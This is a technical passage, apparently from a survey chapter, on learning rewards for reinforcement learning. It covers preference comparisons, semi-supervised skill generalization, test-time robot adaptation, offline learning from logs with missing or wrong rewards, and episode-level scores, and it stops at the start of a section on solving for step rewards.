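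Other work focuses on which behavior to show the teacher. In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan ahead. A plan's score increases with both its predicted reward and the uncertainty of the learned models of the reward, the environment and the long-run value. The agent seeks out behavior it can learn from while labels remain, then switches to its learned policy. It succeeded earlier than the alternatives in most of the robotic manipulation tasks tested. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves regret bounds for a related approach that selects informative comparisons in batches, so that several people can answer at once.

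A milder form of the Pong failure appears in this work. A query can look informative because the predictors disagree about it, yet be useless because it concerns behavior the policy no longer produces. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes two methods that address this problem. QPA chooses queries that match the current policy, and PPE explores more around that policy.

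Reward learning also seems to need some minimum number of comparisons. *PAWS* (2026) reports that with only 50, several existing methods did worse than behavior cloning, which copies recorded behavior. Its own method did better than the baselines on all its locomotion tasks. Part of the evaluation used comparisons from ten non-authors, who each made 50 per task.

### Do simulated teachers flatter the method?

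Most of these label counts come from simulated teachers, which compare clips using the true reward. This lets researchers run many experiments quickly and measure the return exactly. But a simulated teacher makes no mistakes, and it judges each clip by adding up the rewards of its steps, as the Bradley-Terry predictor assumes people do. Researchers therefore can't use these experiments to test whether people judge clips that way.

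*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows how much depends on that assumption. It compares the usual model with one in which people prefer the clip that loses less reward compared with the best possible behavior. Each learner was given simulated preferences generated by the model it assumed, which is the ideal condition for both, and the second model still did consistently better.

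Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *B-Pref* that perfect teachers are unrealistic but that evaluating every algorithm on real people would be too slow, so they built simulated teachers with specific flaws. One flips 10% of its answers. Another answers at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it prefers a clip with a reward of 1 to a clip with a reward of 2 about 27% of the time. Others declare ties, skip pairs in which both clips are bad, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

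PEBBLE and the modernized 2017 method learned well from perfect teachers and from teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly when some answers were wrong. On the four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs helped, perhaps because a forced choice between nearly equal clips is misleading. Lee and colleagues gave each teacher only one flaw, and acknowledge that such a teacher may not match any real person.

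Two later methods try to deal with these flaws directly. During training, *RIME* (2024) filters out answers that look like mistakes. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs whose clips show clearly different motion, because a person may be unable to tell apart the clips on which the predictors disagree. Experiments with a perfect teacher can't measure the benefit of this selection, because a perfect teacher can always tell the clips apart.

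Experiments with human comparisons suggest that weighting all steps equally is a weakness. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained several predictors on the same human comparisons, then used the predicted rewards to train policies on recorded data. Their own predictor accounts for the earlier steps of a clip and gives some steps more weight than others.

| Tasks | True reward | Standard predictor | Preference Transformer |
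|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through mazes (score) | 58.79 | 20.16 | 49.35 |
| Locomotion (score) | 84.37 | 62.43 | 83.72 |
| Robotic manipulation (% success) | 78.56 | 72.81 | 74.66 |

In the mazes, the standard predictor reached about a third of the score obtained with the true reward. The human labels were identical, so the difference comes from how the predictors used them.

Simulated labels don't always make a method look better than human labels do, though. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), two of the three methods did about as well with simulated labels as with human ones. The third, which combined the Preference Transformer with an algorithm for learning from recorded data, did much worse with simulated labels.

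## Carrying a reward from labeled to unlabeled conditions

A laboratory can have sensors that track the position of every object, so a robot practicing there can receive a reward on every attempt, but a home has no such sensors. Finn and colleagues designed their version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning for this situation. The learner receives rewards in a small set of labeled conditions but not in a larger set of unlabeled ones, and its policy must work in both. In their example, a car learns to drive on closed courses and then has to drive on highways and city streets.

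The 2016 proposal limits labels by episode, so the labeled evenings can be a representative sample of everything the office robot does. Finn and colleagues limit them by place, as if the inspector graded every evening the robot spent on the ground floor and never went upstairs. The robot can practice on the ground floor without limit, but more graded evenings there would teach it nothing about the carpets on the second floor.

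Labels are therefore not especially scarce in this setting. In the experiments below, between 16% and 45% of the training episodes had reward labels. The advantage is that nobody has to measure a reward outside the laboratory.

### Inferring a reward from good behavior

The usual approach is to train a policy in the labeled conditions and hope that it works elsewhere. Finn and colleagues expected a reward to carry over better than a policy because it depends less on the surroundings. For example, a robot arm's weight affects how hard it must push, but not a reward based on the distance from its hand to the target. The simplest method is reward regression, which fits a reward predictor to the labeled conditions, then trains the policy in the unlabeled ones on the predicted rewards. The predictor stays fixed while the policy trains, so it learns nothing from the unlabeled conditions.

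Finn and colleagues' own method, semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G), uses *inverse reinforcement learning* instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain good behavior, usually demonstrated by a human expert. For example, if a skilled cleaner always walks around the lobby rug even though walking across it is shorter, crossing the rug probably lowers the reward.

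Many rewards can explain the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything would also be consistent with the cleaner's detour, since every route would then be equally good. S3G avoids this problem by assuming that better episodes are more probable by a definite amount:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp(R(\tau)), \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R(\tau')).$$

$R(\tau)$ is the return of episode $\tau$, and $Z$ is the normalizing constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only three episodes were possible, with returns of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two episodes, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. An all-zero reward would give each of the three episodes a probability of one third, so it would poorly explain a cleaner who strongly prefers the first route.

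Real experts may not follow this formula. But in S3G the demonstrator is the agent's own earlier policy, which learned to maximize its return plus a bonus for varied behavior. The best policy for that objective produces episodes with roughly the probabilities the formula gives.

### Estimating the normalizing constant

S3G fits the learned reward $\tilde R$ by maximizing $\tilde R(\tau) - \log Z$ over the demonstrations, which makes them as probable as possible. Without the $\log Z$ term, S3G could improve the fit indefinitely by raising the reward of every episode. The term ensures that the fit improves only when the demonstrations' reward rises relative to that of everything else the agent might do.

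That comparison includes far too many episodes to add up. With 5 actions and 200 steps there are about $10^{140}$ sequences of actions, and a robot with continuously adjustable motors has infinitely many. *Importance sampling* estimates the sum from $n$ episodes drawn from some known distribution $q$, dividing each term by the probability of drawing it:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\tilde R(\tau_i))}{q(\tau_i)}.$$

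The choice of $q$ strongly affects the estimate of $Z$. Suppose there are 1,000 possible episodes, of which 10 have a return of 5 and the rest have a return of 0. The true $Z$ is 10 × 148.4 + 990 ≈ 2,474. If the program draws 20 episodes uniformly, there is an 82% chance that it misses all 10 good episodes and estimates 1,000. If it draws exactly one good episode, it estimates about 8,400. If half of its draws instead come from the 10 good episodes, each good draw contributes 2,968 and each of the others 1,980, so even a small sample gives an estimate close to the true $Z$.

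The best choice is $q$ proportional to $\exp(\tilde R)$, for which every draw gives exactly $Z$. A policy trained on $\tilde R$ with the bonus for variety produces this same distribution. Improving the policy therefore also improves the estimate that the next reward update needs. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, introduced this combination for learning from expert demonstrations, and S3G adapts it in five steps:

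1. Train a policy on the true reward in the labeled conditions.
2. Record episodes from that policy to serve as demonstrations.
3. Run a second policy in the unlabeled conditions, and add its episodes to a pool that already contains the demonstrations.
4. Update the learned reward to make the demonstrations more probable, using the pool to estimate $Z$.
5. Improve the second policy on the learned reward, then return to step 3.

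The demonstrations belong in the pool because the second policy produces few useful episodes at first, and an estimate of $Z$ from those alone would be very noisy. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes how to reduce the noise further by dividing each term by the average of the episode's probabilities under the demonstrations and under the policy. For example, suppose an episode with $\exp(\tilde R) = 148$ has probability 0.05 under the demonstrations and 0.0001 under the policy. Its term is about 5,900 when divided by the average, compared with about 1.5 million when divided by the policy's probability alone.

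S3G does not use the true rewards after step 1. It infers the reward from the trained agent's behavior, so it also inherits that agent's faults. If the ground-floor policy regularly skips the corners, S3G treats the skipped corners in that policy's demonstrations as good work.

### Results on four simulated tasks

Finn and colleagues designed four tasks in a physics simulator, with unlabeled conditions that were harder or more varied than the labeled ones. They compared S3G with the plain policy from step 1, reward regression, and an oracle that received the true reward in the unlabeled conditions.

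| Task | Labeled → unlabeled conditions | Plain policy | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point around an obstacle | Height 0.2 → 0.5 | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach a target with a two-joint arm | Largest mass 70 → 7,000 | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Same arm, target shown in an image | Wider range of targets | 69% | below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Make a cheetah-like robot jump a wall | 0.2 m → 0.5 m | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

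In the first three tasks, success meant getting within 5 cm of the goal. The cheetah had to clear the wall completely, under a tenth of normal gravity. The tests covered a wide range of conditions, including both the labeled and unlabeled ones. S3G beat the plain policy on every task, by 14 to 23 points.

### When the oracle loses

On the obstacle task, the oracle did much worse than S3G and also worse than the plain policy, which had never trained with the tall obstacle. More information can't hurt a perfect learner, so the oracle's training must have gone wrong. Finn and colleagues point to earlier findings that the true reward isn't always the best one to learn from when experience or computing power is limited. For example, if the reward is the negative distance to the goal, a robot pressed against the obstacle has to move away from the goal to get around it, which lowers its reward.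 A reward fitted to episodes that went around the obstacle may reward the detour itself. The learned reward also changes as the policy improves, which may work like a series of gradually harder lessons.

The oracle also trained on fewer episodes. On the obstacle task it used 250, while S3G used 250 labeled and 300 unlabeled ones. On the arm task without images, the oracle used 300 and S3G used 1,100 in total. Extra training can't be the whole explanation, since the oracle did better on the other two tasks, where it also used fewer episodes. But because the episode counts differed, we can't tell how much of S3G's lead came from its learned reward.

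### How reward regression can do worse than nothing

On the arm task, continuing to train with reward regression in the unlabeled conditions reduced success from 75% to 60%. The likely cause is distribution shift, as with the early Pong clips, because the predictor was trained only on arms up to a certain mass and heavier arms move differently. The 29% success rate on the obstacle task is harder to interpret. Training on the true reward reached only 36% there, so even a perfect predictor might have failed.

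S3G can correct such errors. If the learned reward overrates a useless spinning motion, the policy spins more, and the spinning episodes enter the pool and start to dominate the estimate of $Z$. The next update can make the demonstrations more probable by lowering the reward for spinning.

The same correction can lower the reward for good behavior that is missing from the demonstrations. If the ground floor has only tiles, every demonstration shows mopping, so S3G may lower the reward when the robot vacuums the carpets upstairs. The reward model could also learn to tell the floors apart and simply give higher rewards on the ground floor. That was difficult in three of the four tasks because the robot's observations left out the obstacle's height, the arm's mass or the wall's height, but a camera in a real building would show the difference between floors.

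### What three random seeds can support

The results for the obstacle, the arm without images and the cheetah are averages over three training runs that differ only in their random seeds. Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds. Each average would then have a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 12. S3G's 98% against regression's 60% on the arm task would still be a clear difference, but its 79% against 73% on the cheetah task would not. Finn and colleagues claim an advantage over regression only on the three tasks other than the cheetah.

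They also chose the tasks themselves, because the standard benchmarks of the time tested agents in the same conditions they had trained in. They thought S3G would probably work on physical robots because it needed only hundreds of trials on some tasks, but they did not test it on one. The experiments are reasonable evidence that unlabeled practice can help, but much weaker evidence of how much it would help elsewhere.

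### Later work on rewards that generalize

Later researchers looked for broader sources of training data. Singh, Yang and Levine (2017), in *GPLAC*, used weakly labeled images to help robot skills work in visually unfamiliar surroundings, since collecting pictures of many rooms is much easier than practicing in them. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, used broader data to predict the reward. They argue that agents can't learn to generalize until their reward models do. Their detector builds on Flamingo, a model pretrained on images and text. It is trained on human reward annotations to answer whether a picture shows success. This is still a form of reward regression, but pretraining exposes the predictor to far more scenes than a laboratory contains.

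*SOLE-R1* (2026) trains robots with a video-language model as the only source of reward and uses the true success signal only for evaluation. That signal counts an episode as successful if the robot meets the success condition at any moment, so briefly lifting an object and then dropping it would pass. The real-robot results come from one seed and the simulation results from three.

### Adapting a robot after deployment

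A robot that meets new conditions during operation may have no reward model. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) instead use the *critic*, a network that estimates the value $Q$ of an action. Many algorithms train a critic together with the policy, and engineers often discard the critic once training ends. Alfarra and colleagues keep it frozen and adjust the walking policy as the robot runs, toward actions with high estimated $Q$.

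A critic is riskier to carry over than a reward. A reward for moving forward means the same on ice as on concrete. A critic trained on concrete also reflects how feet grip concrete, so it may assign a high value to a fast step that would end in a fall on ice. The researchers found that simply maximizing $Q$ recovered part of the lost performance but could become unstable under severe changes.

The improved method, TEMPO, adds a bonus for uncertainty. The critic outputs a probability distribution over possible values, and TEMPO maximizes $Q + \lambda \mathcal{H}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the distribution is. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an action with value 9.8 and spread 1.0 scores higher (10.3) than one with value 10 and spread 0.2 (10.1). The bonus discourages updates that rely on overconfident estimates, but it could also push the robot toward actions that are uncertain because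 they are dangerous.

TEMPO also prioritizes situations with low predicted value, storing each one with a score of roughly $1/Q$. A slip that the critic values at 2 gets a score of 0.5, while a steady step valued at 10 gets 0.1. But if the critic wrongly values the slip at 10, TEMPO is unlikely to store or practice it.

Alfarra and colleagues tested two four-legged robots and a humanoid in simulation, with added weight, rough ground or low friction. They report improvements of up to 80% in one part of the paper and up to 50% in another. A physical four-legged robot with an extra weight on one calf also improved. The simulated policies had trained only on flat ground, without the random variations engineers often add for robustness, so they may have had more lost performance to recover than a typical deployed robot would.

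Other methods from 2026 use different signals:

- Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, train a policy alongside a model that predicts the outcome of each action. When an object moves less than predicted, their system revises its estimate of the physical conditions, and the policy acts on the revised estimate.
- *RoboAda* (2026) keeps the policy frozen and weighs several explicit hypotheses about what has changed in the robot's body.
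- *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) uses the robot's own unused plans. Suppose a robot plans 16 movements, carries out 8 and then plans again. The 8 leftover movements cover the same moments as the start of the new plan. If something obscures the camera in between, they still reflect the clear view, so the method trains the policy to match them. Later leftovers come from the adapted policy, so an early mistake can become the next training target, as with pseudo-labels.

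These signals can help a robot recover a skill when its body or surroundings change, but the robot can't use any of them to detect that the goal has changed.

### Does the same reward hold everywhere?

Finn and colleagues assume that one reward function applies in all conditions, labeled and unlabeled. Their simulations satisfy this by design, since the arm should reach the target regardless of the arm's weight. The results therefore can't show what happens when the assumption fails.

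Suppose the papers upstairs are either trash, in which case shredding a pile earns +1, or somebody's records, in which case it earns −3. Leaving them alone earns 0. The graded evenings on the ground floor are identical in both cases, and so are the unlabeled transitions upstairs, because paper shreds the same way whoever owns it. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases from this data. If the robot shreds a pile with probability $x$, its expected reward falls short of the best possible by $1 - x$ when the papers are trash and by $3x$ when they are records. Choosing $x = 0.25$ minimizes the worst-case shortfall, which is then 0.75 per pile in either case. More unlabeled practice doesn't reduce this shortfall, but a single reliable grade for a shredded pile would show which case holds.

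Even if the labeled and unlabeled conditions share a reward function, the labels provide no direct evidence about the reward in situations that the labeled conditions leave out. For example, labels collected on a closed driving course without pedestrians don't cover how a car should behave around them.

Engineers could check for some of these problems by holding back a few labeled conditions, learning the reward from the others, and testing whether it ranks the held-back episodes correctly. This is a fair test if the labeled and unlabeled conditions come from the same distribution, as Finn and colleagues assume in their definition. Their own tasks don't fit that assumption well, since every labeled obstacle had a height of 0.2 and every unlabeled one a height of 0.5. In such cases, a reward could rank the held-back episodes correctly and still be wrong in the unlabeled conditions.

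## Recorded data in which most rewards are missing

In S3G, the robot could practice in the unlabeled conditions. Where trials are dangerous or expensive, a learner may have only a record of past behavior, such as a robot's logs or a hospital's files. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from a fixed log like this, without new trials. Rewards are often missing from most of the log because cameras and motors record states and actions automatically, while a person may have to add the rewards afterwards. Hospital files often contain an easier-to-measure surrogate for the missing outcome.

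### Why offline learners are pessimistic

Q-learning values a state by the action with the highest estimated value there, even if the log hardly covers that action, so it tends to favor overestimated actions. Suppose the office log contains 100 cases of mopping the hallway, with an estimated value of 5, and one case of emptying the bucket onto the floor, with an estimated value of 9 because that evening happened to end well. A robot that was still practicing would empty the bucket again, flood the hallway and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't try the action again, so its estimate stays at 9, and Bellman updates spread that error to every state that leads to the hallway.

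Offline algorithms therefore penalize actions that the log covers poorly. One common penalty is $\beta / \sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in that state. With $\beta = 10$, mopping scores 5 − 1 = 4 and emptying the bucket scores 9 − 10 = −1. Other algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, or lower the estimated value of actions outside the log. All of these methods steer the learner away from actions with little data, and unlabeled evenings add data about where actions lead.

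### Giving every unlabeled step the lowest reward

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies one of the simplest ways to use unlabeled steps. The method gives each one the lowest reward the task allows, rescaled to 0, and then runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the whole log, without a reward predictor.

Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fraction $f$ of the recordings of some action has labels, and zero-labeling fills in the missing rewards with 0. The average recorded reward for an action worth $r$ is then $f r$, so zero-labeling can underestimate an action's reward but never overestimate it. A reward predictor errs in both directions, and the policy drifts toward actions whose rewards the predictor overestimates.

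If the labeled evenings are a random 1% of the log, $f$ is 0.01 everywhere. Every reward shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best, although a pessimism penalty of fixed size counts 100 times as much relative to the rewards. The bias does harm when $f$ varies, for example if the inspector visits only the ground floor. Suppose one way of cleaning has a true reward of 0.5 and a better way has a true reward of 1. If all recordings of the first have labels but only a tenth of the second do, their average rewards in the log will be 0.5 and 0.1.

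Yu and colleagues weigh this bias against the sampling error, which comes from having too few recordings. The effective length of the task is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. In their bound, the reward bias grows in proportion to $H$ and the sampling error in proportion to $H^2$, so extra data helps most in long tasks. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings per state, so a log 100 times larger cuts it to a tenth. Reducing it by a factor of $H$ takes about $H^2$ times as much data as the labeled part alone, or 10,000 times as much when $H = 100$.

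### Failures, successes and crashes

How accurate zero labels are depends on the task's rewards. Suppose a robot earns 1 on the step that finishes the floor and 0 on every other step. If the robot never finishes during an unlabeled evening, labeling every step 0 is correct; if it does finish, only the finishing step's label is too low.

Suppose the robot scores −1 for falling down the stairs and −0.2 for the battery charge used in taking the long way round. The log contains 100 falls and 100 long trips, and the inspector has graded all the long trips but only 10 of the falls. If the engineers record each ungraded fall as 0, the falls average −0.1 and the long trips −0.2, so the robot learns to take the stairs.

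Yu and colleagues' rule avoids this because the lowest reward here is −1. The ungraded falls get −1, which is their true reward. Falls then average −1 and long trips average −0.2. If the inspector had graded only 10 of the long trips, their average would be −0.92, which is far too low but still higher than the average for falls.

Rescaling rewards also needs care. Adding 1 to every reward, so that the lowest becomes 0, doesn't change how episodes rank if they all last equally long. But if an episode ends when the robot finishes its task, the return of a 5-step success rises from 1 to 6, while the return of 200 steps of wandering rises from 0 to 200.

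### Results of zero-labeling

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper, using 10,000 labeled steps and a million unlabeled ones. The table gives average scores over ten runs, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy.

| Labeled steps | Unlabeled steps | Labeled steps only | Zero-labeling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
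| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

In the last row, the score rises tenfold even though the zeros mark expert behavior as worthless. This happens because a pessimistic policy stays close to the log, and 99% of this log is expert behavior. In the third row, the random data adds no good behavior and, according to Yu and colleagues, little useful coverage, so the reward bias dominates. In the second row, the oracle does no better than zero-labeling, so wrong rewards can't explain why the extra data hurt.

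Zero-labeling had its largest advantage over a reward predictor in a maze that a four-legged robot has to cross. In the medium-sized maze, zero-labeling scored 82.7 and the oracle 83.1, while using the labeled steps alone scored 17.2 and the reward predictor scored 0.0. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor couldn't generalize from so few labels.

Yu and colleagues found that about 60% of the unlabeled data in their diagnostic analysis succeeded at the task, so a majority of failures probably doesn't explain why zero-labeling works.

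They also combined zero-labeling with a filter that keeps an unlabeled step only if its estimated value is high compared with the values of the labeled steps. The filter raised the result in the third row from 9.9 to 33.2. On a simulated door-opening task with 152,000 labeled steps, zero-labeling alone cut the success rate from 14.8% to 0%, and adding the filter raised it to 30%.

### Learning the reward from a few annotated episodes

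The alternative is to learn the missing rewards. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) did this for a simulated robot arm that worked from camera images. The arm had four tasks: putting an object into a box, inserting one, sliding one and stacking a banana. Each task had a log of about 8,000 episodes, half of them available for training the reward predictor. The reward was 1 when the task was solved and 0 otherwise.

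The study compared two kinds of label. A *time-step annotation* marks every step of an episode as solved or not. A *demonstration* is an episode known to succeed, with no indication of when. Depending on the task, the predictor learned from 16 to 47 annotated episodes or from 181 to 371 demonstrations.

With time-step annotations, the best method trained the predictor on the annotated steps and on the unlabeled steps marked 0. As a result, zero-labeling affects the policy only through the predictor. The training loss gives the annotated and unlabeled sets equal weight regardless of their size. If images of a solved task make up 5% of the annotated steps and 2% of the unlabeled ones, the best prediction for such an image is 5 / (5 + 2) ≈ 0.71. For an image that appears only in unsolved steps, it is 0. The false zeros therefore lower the predicted reward for solved steps, but it stays above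 the reward for unsolved ones.

With demonstrations, the best method assumed that the task is unsolved before some fixed step of each demonstration and solved after it. It then split the data in two, trained a predictor on each half, and used each predictor to relabel the other half, so that neither could repeat labels it had memorized. Repeating this a few times made the results depend less on the initial settings.

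Both methods scored close to policies trained on the true rewards. Behavior cloning on the demonstrations reached only a third to two thirds of those scores. A predictor trained on the annotated steps alone was unreliable, and even with eight times as many annotations, it seldom matched a predictor that also used unlabeled steps.

These label counts exclude a further 59 to 101 annotated episodes per task, which Konyushkova and colleagues used to test and choose among many versions of each predictor. Including those, the time-step method used 95 to 117 annotated episodes. That is still little more than 1% of the log, but several times the 16 to 47 used for training. The annotations also came from the simulator's true reward, so they contained no human mistakes.

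### When an imperfect predictor is good enough

Some predictors that classified steps poorly still produced good policies. Konyushkova and colleagues attribute this to their offline algorithm, critic-regularized regression (CRR), which copies actions from the log and gives more weight to those its critic values highly. A wrong reward can make CRR copy the wrong recorded action, but it can't move the policy far from the recorded actions. Another algorithm, D4PG, adjusts its policy toward whatever action the critic rates highest. With the true rewards, D4PG learned reasonably well on two tasks and made some progress on the other two. With a learned reward, it failed on all four, while CRR still did well.

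Very accurate predictors reliably led to good policies. Among less accurate predictors, accuracy was only a rough guide to policy quality, and it was hard to tell in advance which one would work best.

### What more unlabeled data can't fix

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of how far unlabeled data can help. They assume that rewards and transitions are both linear functions of $d$ known features. Let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the numbers of labeled and unlabeled steps, and let $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each set covers what the best policy would do. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

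$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0 C_0 + N_1 C_1}} \; + \; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0 C_0}}.$$

The first term comes from uncertainty about where actions lead, which labeled and unlabeled data both reduce. The second comes from uncertainty about rewards, which only labeled data reduces. Adding 99,000 unlabeled steps to 1,000 labeled ones with equal coverage therefore cuts the first term to a tenth and leaves the second unchanged. Halving the second term takes four times as many labels.

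Their algorithm, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), trains ten reward predictors and lowers the predicted reward where they disagree. In its simplest form, the reward for an unlabeled step is

$$\hat r = \max(\mu - k\sigma,\; 0),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their spread and $k$ sets the degree of pessimism. With $k = 2$, a familiar step with $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ gets 0.6, while an unfamiliar one with $\mu = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ gets 0. Plain reward prediction is the case $k = 0$. Zero-labeling is the limit of very large $k$.

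In practice, PDS starts from the lowest of the ten predictions and sets $k$ automatically. $k$ grows as the average predicted reward on unlabeled steps falls further below the average on labeled ones. If the predictors overrate the unlabeled steps so much that the two averages are equal, $k$ drops to zero, and taking the lowest prediction is the only remaining protection against overestimated rewards.

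The linear assumption is strong, and later theory relaxes it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also relabels unlabeled data with an estimated reward function, but uses kernel methods, which can represent nonlinear relationships.

### Two opposite results on the same tasks

Hu and colleagues also tested zero-labeling on the tasks Yu and colleagues used, in which a simulated robot arm opens and closes a door and a drawer. The results of the two experiments are in different units, so only the order within a column can be compared.

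| Method, average over four tasks | Yu and colleagues (% success) | Hu and colleagues (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled steps only | 33.4 | 52.4 |
| Zero-labeling | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Reward predictor | 41.0 | 105.5 |
| PDS | not tested | 119.1 |
| Oracle | 59.4 | 113.0 |

The reward predictor did worse than zero-labeling overall in one experiment and much better in the other. It was far better at closing the door in both, with 99.3% success against 12.3% in the first experiment and a score of 110.8 against 0.0 in the second. The results differed for opening the drawer, where the predictor had 13.3% success against 61.8% for zero-labeling in the first experiment, but scored 102.6 against 30.4 in the second. Hu and colleagues suggest that zero-labeling suffered because the unlabeled data was good, which makes a label of 0 very wrong. But the ranking of the two labeling methods probably also depends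 on the offline algorithm. Yu and colleagues used CQL, which pushes down the values of actions outside the logged data, while Hu and colleagues used IQL, which avoids evaluating such actions.

Results on the hopper differ even more. With random labeled data and expert unlabeled data, Hu and colleagues measured 4.3 for zero-labeling, compared with 95.9 in the earlier experiment. Their log had 50,000 labeled and 100,000 unlabeled steps, so only two thirds of it was expert behavior. Their oracle, which uses the true rewards, scored 40.1, while PDS scored 92.3. On a two-legged walker, the oracle scored 15.8 and PDS scored 101.4. Since true rewards did so much worse than predicted ones, the scores depend on something besides the accuracy of the rewards.

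### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline algorithms on logs in which they had replaced every reward with 0, a random number, or the negative of the true reward. The resulting policies often did better than the ones that had produced the logs, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards.

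Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. In the hopper logs, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings are usually the best ones. A pessimistic learner assigns very low values to anything outside the log. In ATAC, one of the algorithms they tested, an estimated value can fall to twice the worst return possible under the recorded rewards. If every step scores −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, hopping forever is worth −100, while a fall that leads out of the data can be valued as low as −200. The robot therefore learns to stay upright even though every step is penalized. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

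The table shows how many steps, out of 1,000, each policy lasted before falling. The recorded policies lasted 457 steps on the hopper and 840 on the walker. Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the logs for the wrong-reward runs. They also ran the true rewards on logs without the falls, which is a fairer comparison.

| Robot and algorithm | True rewards | True rewards, falls deleted | Zero rewards, falls deleted | Negated rewards, falls deleted |
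|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATAC | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 998 |
| Hopper, CQL | 851 | 504 | 595 | 962 |
| Hopper, IQL | 571 | 446 | 539 | 631 |
| Walker, ATAC | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker, CQL | 991 | 130 | 105 | 322 |
| Walker, IQL | 930 | 517 | 831 | 739 |

Most of CQL's loss on the walker comes from deleting the falls, since it did nearly as badly with true rewards once they were gone. Comparing the first column with the last two therefore overstates how much CQL depends on correct rewards there. With the falls deleted, zero rewards kept the robot up longer than true rewards in five of the six rows, but the task also rewards speed.

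Rewards mattered more on other logs. A simulated cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't show how good the behavior was, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavior cloning. Learning from logs that mix many different policies also required good rewards, because these logs contain many ways to keep an episode going and only some of them are good. Adding broad unlabeled data therefore gives the learner better behavior to choose from, but also makes the choice depend more on the rewards.

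The finding weakens the hopper experiments as evidence for any method of filling in rewards. When adding expert data labeled with zero reward raises a score from 9.6 to 95.9, the policy's success may depend on the logged data and hardly at all on the 10,000 true labels. A simple control would set the labeled rewards to zero as well and measure how far the score falls, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Konyushkova and colleagues include this run in their main comparisons. Konyushkova and colleagues also trained their behavior-cloning baseline on a few hundred demonstrations and the other policies on thousands of episodes, so some of the gap may come from the extra data. D4PG's failure with a learned reward does show that rewards mattered on the arm tasks, at least for that algorithm.

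The door and drawer results are less likely to be affected by helpful bias in the data. Li and colleagues found such a bias in data from that set of tasks only after they changed the simulator to end an episode at success. In the original version, every episode lasts 500 steps.

Li and colleagues propose a measure of how much a log helps policies earn high returns even when its rewards are wrong. They train one policy each on zero, random and negated rewards, and evaluate all three with the true reward. The measure is the best achievable return divided by the difference between it and the lowest of the three returns. If the best achievable return is 100 and the three policies earn 90, 85 and 80, the measure is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. If the lowest return is 10 instead, the measure is about 1.1, and the log is a much better test of a reward-labeling method.

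This pessimism can also keep a robot from doing what the user wants. If the people who recorded the office log never cleaned the third-floor kitchen, a pessimistic robot will avoid cleaning it too, even if the rewards are corrected, because the log contains no example of cleaning it.

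## One score for a whole episode

An expert who reviews finished work often gives it a single grade. The office inspector might check the building each morning and write down one number for the whole evening. Every evening then has a label, unlike in the logs of the previous section, but the grade doesn't show which of the robot's 200 steps raised or lowered it.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) give two reasons to ask for only one score per episode. Scoring every action of a self-driving car would be very expensive, and people might refuse to do it. Asking for more ratings can also change the answers, since users who have to rate each screen of an interface may lose patience and become more negative about all of it.

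The plain policy gradient can use a single score for a whole episode directly, because it multiplies the update for every action in the episode by the return. But Efroni and colleagues note that when good behavior is hard to find, the number of episodes this method needs can grow exponentially with episode length. Planning and Bellman updates need a reward for every step, so Efroni and colleagues reconstruct those rewards from the episode scores.

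### Solving for the step rewards

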